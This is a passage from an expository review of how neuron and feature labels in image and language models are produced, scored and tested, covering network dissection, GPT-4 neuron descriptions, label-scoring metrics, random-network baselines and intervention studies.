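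- the network's behaviours, to find the share that somebody has explained
- the connections between units, to find the share whose role somebody has explained

The table applies all five to well-documented examples of each approach.

| Approach | Units | Concepts | Activation range | Behaviours | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 81 of 256 channels detect an object (AlexNet) | about a quarter of 1,197 (ResNet) | strongest 0.5% | none without ablation | none |
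| Compositional explanations | 69% of 128 sampled channels have a meaningful formula (ResNet-18) | only those on the list | strongest 0.5%, or all non-zero activations in the clustered version | none without ablation | none |
| Language-model descriptions | all 307,200 neurons, of which 0.3–0.6% score at least 0.8 (GPT-2 XL) | no fixed list | mainly the strongest | none | none |
| Hand-traced circuit of attention heads | 26 of 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | no list | whatever occurs on the task | one | those between the 26 heads |
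| Attribution graphs | about a tenth of the nodes active on a prompt, after pruning | no list | whatever occurs on the prompt | satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | those active on the prompt, except the ones that form attention patterns |

### Channels and concepts

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, network dissection labels 81 of the 256 channels (about a third) as object detectors, using an IoU cut-off of 0.04. Several channels often detect the same object, so these 81 detect only 40 different objects, or 7% of the 584 in Broden.

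Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this count may favour large networks, which have more channels to match. As a share of channels, VGG came first. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768, the layer detected many more concepts and the network's accuracy stayed almost the same. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added little.

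Bau and colleagues later tested VGG-16 against a longer list of 1,825 concepts. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, or 5% of the list. With one label per channel, 512 channels could match at most 28% of the list.

Freiesleben finds such numbers unimpressive. He points out that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units exceed an IoU of 0.04 with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

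His claim about units seems too harsh. A quarter of 1,197 is about 300 concepts, so at least 300 of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of ResNet-152 must have passed, and he adds that most concepts match many channels. The much smaller ResNet-18 does better still. Mu and Andreas list its channels in numerical order, without picking good examples, and 24 of the first 33 have a single concept with an IoU above 0.04. (They used only part of Broden, so the two networks aren't strictly comparable.)

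His claim about concepts fits the other evidence better. The 512 channels in ResNet-18 share only about 196 single-concept labels, which is 18% of the 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used. Fifteen channels got the label "pool table".

A concept may match no channel because the network doesn't need it, in which case its absence isn't a gap in the explanation. For example, Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs, since its input contained no colour. The network may also spread the concept over several channels, which dissection cannot detect. Only this second case would support Freiesleben's view that networks don't represent human concepts in single units.

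Human judgements give another estimate of how many units have a good label. In the rating experiment by Bau and colleagues, raters found 22% of the channels in AlexNet's first layer interpretable and also accepted dissection's labels for them. In the fifth layer, the figure was 54%.

### When the right word is missing

Dissection cannot distinguish a channel that responds to nothing in particular from one that responds to something nobody annotated. Zhou and colleagues cite a channel that detects the corner of a room, a concept missing from Broden. A channel that detects something narrower than any concept in Broden, such as the leg of a wooden stool, would also score badly, because it fires on only a small part of each region labelled "chair".

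The channel in ResNet-18 that detects vertical rails shows how this happens. Broden has no annotation for vertical rails, but it does have cradles, buses and fire escapes, which often contain them. Suppose the channel fires on 500 pixels, all of them vertical rails, with 100 on cradles, 100 on buses, 100 on fire escapes and the rest elsewhere. Suppose also that each of the three concepts covers 2,200 pixels, with no overlap.

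The IoU with "cradle" is then 100/2,600, or 0.038. The other two concepts score the same, so the channel does not count as a detector of anything under dissection. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" scores 300/6,800, or 0.044, which passes the threshold, but a reader who hasn't seen the images will probably conclude that the channel is polysemantic. If somebody had annotated vertical rails, and the channel fired on all of them, the IoU would be 1.

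Labelling fails in the same way on real channels. Nine of the first 33 channels in ResNet-18 have no single concept with an IoU above 0.04, but Mu and Andreas judged only four of these nine polysemantic. They found a common theme within each of the other five: debris, horizontal lines, dome-like things, houses and bridges. The best single label was "boxing ring" for the horizontal-lines channel (IoU 0.038) and "cockpit" for the dome-like-things channel (0.032). Mu and Andreas therefore warn against taking the lack of an explanation as proof that a model does not encode a concept.

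One remedy is to add the missing concept to the list. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that a neuron labelled "trade name" seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which were not on their list. They added these concepts, had the segmentation model outline them, and ran the search again. The new label included the added concepts and had a higher IoU. This is a fair test of the user's guess, because the user changes only the list and the search rejects any new concept that fits worse than the old ones. But somebody first has to look at the images and make the guess. Segmentation models also still handle patterns poorly, so adding "vertical rails" to the list might not be enough.

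The list of labels also has to suit the network's task. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a classifier of bird species on general scene photographs, one of its best matches was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33. They asked 100 people to rate the labels' relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Labels from the general scenes averaged 1.5, and labels from a list made for birds averaged 4.3.

### Weaker activations

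Network dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, so even a good label covers only the strongest ones. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method from La Rosa and colleagues, extends labelling to the rest.

1. Collect all the non-zero activations of a unit across the dataset.
2. Sort them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby numbers together.
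3. For each range, mark the pixels where the activation falls inside it, and search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

La Rosa and colleagues chose five ranges because using more mostly produced the same labels again.

Some of the resulting formulas are uninformative because they are unions of colours that the search also returns for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues call a range with such a formula unspecialised, and counted these ranges in 128 randomly chosen units from each of two networks.

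| Share of unspecialised ranges | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ReLU, no negative activations) | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 (no ReLU, negative activations possible) | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In both networks, the empty labels are concentrated around zero activation, which is the lowest range in ResNet-18 and the middle range in DenseNet-161. Strongly negative activations in DenseNet-161 get specific labels about as often as strongly positive ones, but network dissection does not cover the negative ones.

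La Rosa and colleagues often found what they call progressive specialisation between the empty labels and the strongest activations, in which weaker activations match general things such as buildings or sky and stronger ones match more specific objects. One unit, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. The weaker activations also tend to surround the object that causes the strong ones. The usual label for such a unit is correct but describes only the most specific part of what the unit responds to.

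Other units respond to unrelated things at different strengths. This helps explain why the share of units judged polysemantic rises from 31% for the strongest activations to about 85% across all five ranges. Some of this rise is automatic, because a unit must now show a single meaning across five formulas instead of one. But in preliminary experiments, La Rosa and colleagues found that the network uses several ranges when it makes decisions, so the weaker activations can't safely be ignored as noise.

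The formulas don't explain all parts of the activation range equally well. In the highest range, the average formula covers 22% of the area where the activation falls in that range. In the lowest range it covers 54%, but mainly because a union of common colours covers much of any photograph. The average is 37% over all five ranges but only 27% over the top three, where almost no labels are empty.

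### A sentence for every neuron

Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has a description, but few of the descriptions have a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI reported over 1,000, and Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700 in a later audit, which is consistent with OpenAI's lower limit. These counts are about 0.33% and 0.55% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

The 0.8 cut-off is strict, and a description that scores 0.7 may still be useful. But the average score was only about 0.15, so most descriptions fall far below any reasonable cut-off. OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. Even the best-described neurons may therefore have weaker activations that their descriptions don't explain, like the units in ResNet-18.

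Choi and colleagues' higher scores for Llama 3.1 8B aren't comparable with these, so they don't show how much the share of well-described neurons has grown.

### Behaviours and connections

Nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do, so it is unclear what share of its behaviours researchers have explained. The share is easier to measure for an image classifier, because each class can count as a behaviour. For each of the 365 kinds of scene that VGG-16 recognises, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 channels in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to that class. Accuracy on the class fell to an average of 53.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead removed the other 492 channels, it fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

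"Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network" reports that channels important to many classes match concepts better than channels important to one class or none. Counting every channel equally therefore probably understates how much the well-labelled channels contribute to classification. But knowing which channels a class depends on doesn't explain how the network combines them.

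Circuit analysis explains each behaviour in more depth than neuron labelling does, but covers far fewer behaviours. The indirect object circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%, and explains one behaviour. Those heads may do other work on other text, so this doesn't mean that 18% of the model's heads are explained.

The best available figure for attribution graphs is that Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so this is not the share of Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour that the graphs explain. Even for that quarter, the explanations are incomplete, because the graphs omit how attention patterns form and contain error nodes that nobody can interpret.

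Connections far outnumber neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, and each neuron can directly affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream. That makes about 46 billion pairs of neurons, not counting routes through attention heads. OpenAI's 307,200 neuron descriptions don't explain any of these connections.

Hand-tracing can explain connections across all inputs or on a single input. Olah and colleagues read the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, and their account applied to every image but covered only a handful of neurons. An attribution graph includes many more units but explains their connections on only one prompt. The same units also fire on other prompts, where different connections may matter.

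## Why can a wrong label score well?

To count the units that have a good label, researchers have to test the labels. Most tests use the inputs that excite a unit most, either alone or mixed with a few random ones. Badly wrong labels can pass these tests.

### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 activations at a marker that BERT adds before the first word. Researchers often use these activations as a summary of the sentence.

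In the Quora questions, the sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are about the meaning of specific songs. In the question-answering passages, they begin with a date and describe a historical event. In the novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would see a clear pattern and label the neuron confidently, but the label would fail on the other two.

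To see how common this is, the team had two people judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a direction's strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from 25 neurons and in 14% of 29 random sets, so most of the patterns weren't imaginary. But the patterns differed between collections, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct ones on average.

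Both judges also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from 33 random mixtures of neurons. By this test, BERT's neurons are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions, whereas a random rotation removed most of the concept detectors that Bau and colleagues had found in AlexNet. One likely reason is that the BERT neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, where the axes have no special role in the computation. Another is that the test is so easy that almost any direction passes it.

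Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the activations alone, so the strongest examples in each collection come from different regions of BERT's activation space.

That explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If a question about a song happens to lie furthest along some direction, other questions about songs lie close behind it, so the ten sentences furthest along share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with songs. Consistent with this, when a direction had a pattern, its strongest examples resembled one another's close neighbours more than when it had none.

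The third cause is human error. Some judges found a pattern in little more than half their sets, while one averaged 1.6 patterns per set.

Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. The team sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word occurred in each. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Most of the relations visible in one dataset therefore don't carry over to the others, and the team recommends testing every label on several datasets. Its evidence comes mostly from the last layer of one model, with only an informal look at two earlier layers.

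### How much the strongest examples leave out

The strongest examples can also mislead within a single dataset, because they account for only a small part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 15 photographs that activate a channel most strongly, the only ones MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of the channel's total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. Strong activations matter more than average ones, but they are too few to account for most of a channel's effect.

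They then tested how well existing labels predict activations on new photographs, using an image-and-text model as the simulator. For channels near the end of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.12 for network dissection, 0.09 for MILAN and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. The labels therefore account for about 1 to 4% of the variation in the activations (the square of the correlation).

Their alternative describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, with weights chosen to fit the whole activation range. One channel responded to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dogs when weakly active, but the older labels mentioned only the snow. The average correlation rose to 0.38, which still leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained. Part of the gain may come from using related models to write the labels and to simulate them, although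 the new labels still scored higher with a simulator from a different family. The older methods also never aimed to describe weak activations, so their low scores reflect incomplete labels rather than wrong descriptions of the strongest examples.

### A neuron that fires on pets

Researchers have scored labels in so many ways that the results are hard to compare. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that 19 earlier methods fit one scheme, which they call NeuronEval. For each input, the scheme records the unit's activation and how well the input fits the label, according to annotators, human raters or a model. A metric then turns these two lists of numbers into a score. Network dissection, for example, compares activations with annotated pixels using IoU, and OpenAI's simulation score compares them with a language model's predictions using correlation.

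Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three.

| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

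Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every picture that excites the neuron shows a pet, and every pet is an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. IoU is the only one of the three scores that is highest for "pet" alone.

The most common test of a label is probably to ask people whether it fits the neuron's strongest examples, which measures recall. The raters who compared human labels with those of Bau and colleagues judged labels this way, so they would have had no reason to reject "animal" for the pet neuron.

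### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. Both start with the correct label for a neuron, or the best one available. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit it, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other inputs until it covers twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give the altered label a lower score. To pass, a metric must show a noticeable drop in score for more than 90% of neurons, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated ones that match their label perfectly.

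Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. The table lists these five and some popular metrics that failed, with the share of real neurons for which each metric's score fell.

| Metric | What it measures | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | how closely activations and label rise and fall together | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | the same, without first subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% |
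| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 96% | 99% |
| IoU | overlap divided by the area covered by either | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | share of firing inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on firing inputs and on silent ones | 99% | 54% |
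| Mean activation difference | average activation where the label fits, minus the average elsewhere | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | correlation, on a sample that is half strongest examples | 88% | 60% |

Most of the failures happen because units fire rarely. Suppose a unit fires on 200 of 100,000 inputs. The correct label fits exactly those 200, and an overly broad one also fits 200 others. Switching to the broad label lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5 and the correlation from 1 to 0.71. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.8%, and balanced accuracy from 100% to 99.9%, because both labels correctly exclude the other 99,600 inputs.

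Top-and-random sampling makes the broad label's mistakes even harder to find. In this test, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the unit's strongest examples and 25 random inputs. The random half has about a 5% chance of containing any of the 200 wrongly labelled inputs, so the two labels get the same score in about 95% of samples. OpenAI's sampling has the same bias, although its excerpts each contain many tokens, which gives an overly broad description more chances to fail. Oikarinen and colleagues think this bias explains why Huang and colleagues' audit found low F1 scores for GPT-4 descriptions with very high simulation scores.

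Uniform sampling avoids the bias but needs far more inputs. This is practical in vision, where Oikarinen and Weng could score each label on 10,000 images because their simulator has to process each image only once. Using a large language model as the simulator takes much more computation.

In a separate check, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known meanings, such as the output neurons of classifiers, and measured how consistently each metric scored the correct labels above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. Precision scored 0.80, close to IoU's 0.81, even though precision fails the missing-labels test. Many wrong labels are unrelated to the unit, and even a flawed metric can give those low scores. It becomes unreliable when the wrong label is a narrower or broader version of the right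 one, a mistake that automatic explainers often make.

### Free text and the return of old mistakes

By these tests, network dissection's 2017 metric is sounder than many later methods for scoring free-text labels. Dissection uses annotations for every image, so it can count the places where a concept occurs but the unit does not activate. Nobody has such annotations for free-text labels, so researchers have to take shortcuts when scoring them.

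*CoSy*, for example, has an image generator draw pictures that fit a label, then compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. When its developers tested it on output neurons, the correct labels scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels scored 0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is large, but random labels are easy to reject. Pictures of dogs would excite the pet neuron as reliably as pictures of pets in general, so "dog" would score as well as "pet". Both of the metrics that *CoSy* uses failed the missing-labels test. *CoSy*'s low scores for MILAN, between 0.44 and 0.65, are also hard to interpret, because some of MILAN's labels are phrases such as "white areas", which an image generator may not draw well.

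The opposite mistake, a label that is too broad, is common with sparse autoencoder features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". An automatic description may be just "Tom", which gets a perfect score if every "Tom" in the test text follows "Hello". To see how often this happens, the researchers had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal and suits descriptions of particular words better than descriptions of ideas.

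Even with a good metric, a wrong label can score well if the data is poor. If we remove the cat from the six pictures, "dog" and "pet" both get an IoU of 1 because they now fit the same pictures. Neuron 221 in BERT is a more serious case of this problem. A label about song meanings might get a high correlation on Quora questions even with uniform sampling, and the researcher couldn't tell from that score how the neuron behaves on the novels.

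### Scoring a label without reading it

The way researchers cut and arrange the test data can also give away the answers. Many studies of features use a score called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia has stored many such tests for GPT-2 small. Chen (2026) noticed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the activating texts are all 17 tokens long and that 91% of them have their strongest activation on the middle token.

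A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on 500 random features, while the language models averaged 0.84. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. With the marks at random positions in non-activating texts, the rule still averaged 0.88 but scored higher than the language models in only about half of the runs.

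OpenAI's data has a similar weakness. The published files list each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. Predicting activity on every token of those five, and none on the rest, gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions scored 0.160. GPT-4 was not given the order of the excerpts, so it did not use this shortcut. Still, knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which words matter, is enough to get an average top-and-random score of 0.227.

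The labels still have some value. Chen cut new passages from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random position, and scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The average correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 after shuffling the labels among features. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the cropping did not clearly change which features came out as better explained. But a score of 0.84 means little on its own, because a rule with no access to the label can get 0.98 on the same test.

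### What do random networks score?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a baseline for the unit, as shuffled labels do for the label. If a high score showed that researchers had found part of a learned computation, units in this network should score badly.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. In many cases, the labels for trained and random models scored about the same. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier result of Bricken and colleagues,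 who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its scores.

A random network still processes each token consistently. "Small" enters as the same list of numbers every time, and the random weights turn it into similar activations, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random noise for every occurrence of a token, which destroys this consistency, scores fell to nearly chance.

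A label that scores well on a random network can therefore be correct. A feature may really fire on the word *small*, but that doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. Other labels in the same experiment were clearly wrong. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest examples of one feature all contain the word "trainers", whether it means people, training devices or sports shoes. Llama described the feature as responding to people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations.

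Trained and random models differ in what their features respond to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grows in later layers, where some features fire on many different tokens and still have labels that score well. In random models, the spread stays low, and the features that fire on more tokens tend to have worse labels. The researchers claim only that the average score doesn't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more.

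Researchers have since looked for measures that separate trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores on a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start. Reappearance can therefore serve as a second test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method that works with the network's own dimensions instead of an autoencoder. Its average score was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for an untrained one, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral. None of 175 candidates reached the study's cut-off of 0.75 in the untrained Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the untrained Mistral model. So some combinations of method and score fail the random-network test, while others pass it.

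Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder but not the network. In one version, each feature's output direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The labels for this version's features scored 0.88 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder of the same type. They conclude that current scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

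The result is weaker evidence about labels than it looks. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and in this version training could still change the encoder. "Close" also allowed an angle of up to 37 degrees, which includes a wide range of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The more relevant version froze the encoder at random values, so that training could adjust only each feature's firing threshold and its output. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. The score therefore does fall when firing patterns are random, but it's striking that so many features still passed. This may be partly because the test measures accuracy on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random texts that don't. Like balanced accuracy, that rarely penalises a label for being too broad.

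Another response is to do without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which a person or a language model is given several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Human and model accuracies agreed closely, and a badly written description can't lower a feature's score. But the test measures only whether the activating texts have something visible in common. The "trainers" feature of an untrained network would pass easily, and so would neuron 221, whose activating texts share a different theme in each collection.

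## Does a unit do what its label says?

A good score shows at most that a label fits the inputs on which a unit fires. Someone who reads "days of the week" next to a neuron will usually also assume that the model uses this neuron when it handles days of the week. Huang and colleagues tested both claims in their audit of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, and the descriptions did poorly on the first test and worse on the second.

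### An audit of GPT-4's best descriptions

Huang and colleagues audited 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else, so a description could fail by being too broad or too narrow.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each, to find fitting text that doesn't activate the neuron. To find activations that the description doesn't predict, they searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the description. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and the researchers removed wrong and ambiguous ones.

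On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their descriptions (precision), and 50% of the text on which they fired fit the description (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions contain information about the neurons.

The test counted any activation above zero as firing. This makes high recall harder to reach, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from the strongest examples, while the test gives the weakest activations equal weight. It makes high precision easier to reach, yet more than a third of the text that the descriptions covered still did not make the neurons fire.

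The mistakes are often informative. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fires on them only when they follow the word "on", and it also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another, described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fires about as strongly on "drastic", "major" and "enormous". In a manual check of 100 descriptions with recall errors, at least six involved such opposites. Most of the others involved neurons that also fire on something unrelated but coherent, as expected of polysemantic units.

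Some descriptions are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly unclear about what it covers. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

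### Why ten excerpts miss the mistakes

Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was only −0.1. Part of the reason may be that the simulation scores varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1. But Huang and colleagues also show that a wrong description can easily get a perfect simulation score.

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. The simulation score comes from ten excerpts, five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", about which the description is right. The mistake normally shows only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 1% of all excerpts do, the chance of this is

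1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

In the other 95% of cases, the description can get a perfect score. If only 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of finding the mistake falls to 0.5%. Even at the 1% rate, about 300 random excerpts would be needed for a 95% chance of finding it. The audit avoids this problem by using sentences written to fit the description, about half of which would contain "2001".

The argument applies to descriptions that are too broad, which top-and-random sampling also failed to rule out in the metric tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. The same arithmetic helps to explain the low recall. If a neuron also responds weakly to a second subject that occurs in 1% of excerpts, five random excerpts will usually not include that subject either.

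### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

A description can be right about when a neuron fires even if the model doesn't use the neuron. To test for use, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Their example is a neuron described as responding to years.

1. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", which it completes with "2024".
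2. Run it on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", which it completes with "2001", and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the base prompt again with the neuron set to the recorded value, and let the model compute everything else as usual.

If this neuron carries the year, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron's value doesn't determine which year the model uses here. The operation is the activation patching Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small, but the standard is stricter. The description has to predict the specific new answer, so a general drop in performance doesn't count.

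The experiments used other tasks, two for each of six concepts. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and choosing "he" or "she" for a named person. Each had 256 pairs of prompts, built from words on which GPT-2 XL already gave the right answer.

Huang and colleagues looked for single neurons that mattered and also swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. One ranking used GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, so neurons with a high-scoring description about locations came first for the capitals task. Another was random. The third used activations directly and ranked neurons highest if they fired strongly on the relevant words in the test prompts and weakly on the other words.

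On most tasks, including locations, intervening on GPT-2 XL neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as intervening on random ones. The exception was numbers, where choosing neurons by description worked better than choosing at random but far worse than ranking them by activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation accounted for 80% of the effect.

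The ranking by activation used the words in the test prompts themselves, which partly explains its lead over the descriptions but not why the descriptions did no better than chance. Only about 0.55% of the model's neurons have a description that scores at least 0.8, and these cover every subject, so even the smallest group, the top 1%, must usually have contained many neurons with mediocre descriptions. The result therefore reflects the quality of GPT-4's descriptions as a whole more than that of its best ones.

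### What a failed swap says about one neuron

Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way. This is good evidence against the simplest reading of the labels, that one neuron stores the year or the country, but much weaker evidence that single neurons do nothing.

One reason is redundancy. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments which change one part at a time systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone. If two neurons both carry the year 2023 and the researcher swaps only one, the other may keep the answer at "2024", so both look unused when tested separately. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small hid the role of the ordinary name movers in much the same way.

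*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, that seemed to concern philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model able to write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same setting, the recipes kept their grammar but had placeholders where the ingredients should be, though none of the three labels mentions anything a recipe needs. Suppressing three features disturbs the model more than suppressing one, so the researchers also tried random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

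A unit can also matter to a later unit without affecting the final answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In Pythia 70M, a small language model, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists was found by measuring effects on the model's output. It contained a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained how that feature arose. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead, he found features that detect single numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

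The choice of task matters too. Two neurons may both deserve the label "numbers" even though one detects a number and the other helps to compare two numbers. A unit-conversion task could miss the second neuron. Huang and colleagues accept that success on another task is always possible, though each failure makes the label less credible. Their results also come from a single 2019 model, and Arora and colleagues have since changed Llama's answers about state capitals by steering small sets of neurons.

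### Removing labelled units from vision models

Evidence from image networks is more favourable to labels. In the ski-resort experiment, Bau and colleagues chose channels by how much damage removing them caused, then read their labels. A stricter test is to predict the damage from the label.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* comes closer to this by removing single channels. One channel in the last convolutional layer of a scene-classifying AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. These are selected examples, but for more than half of the channels in the layer, removing that channel alone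 lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

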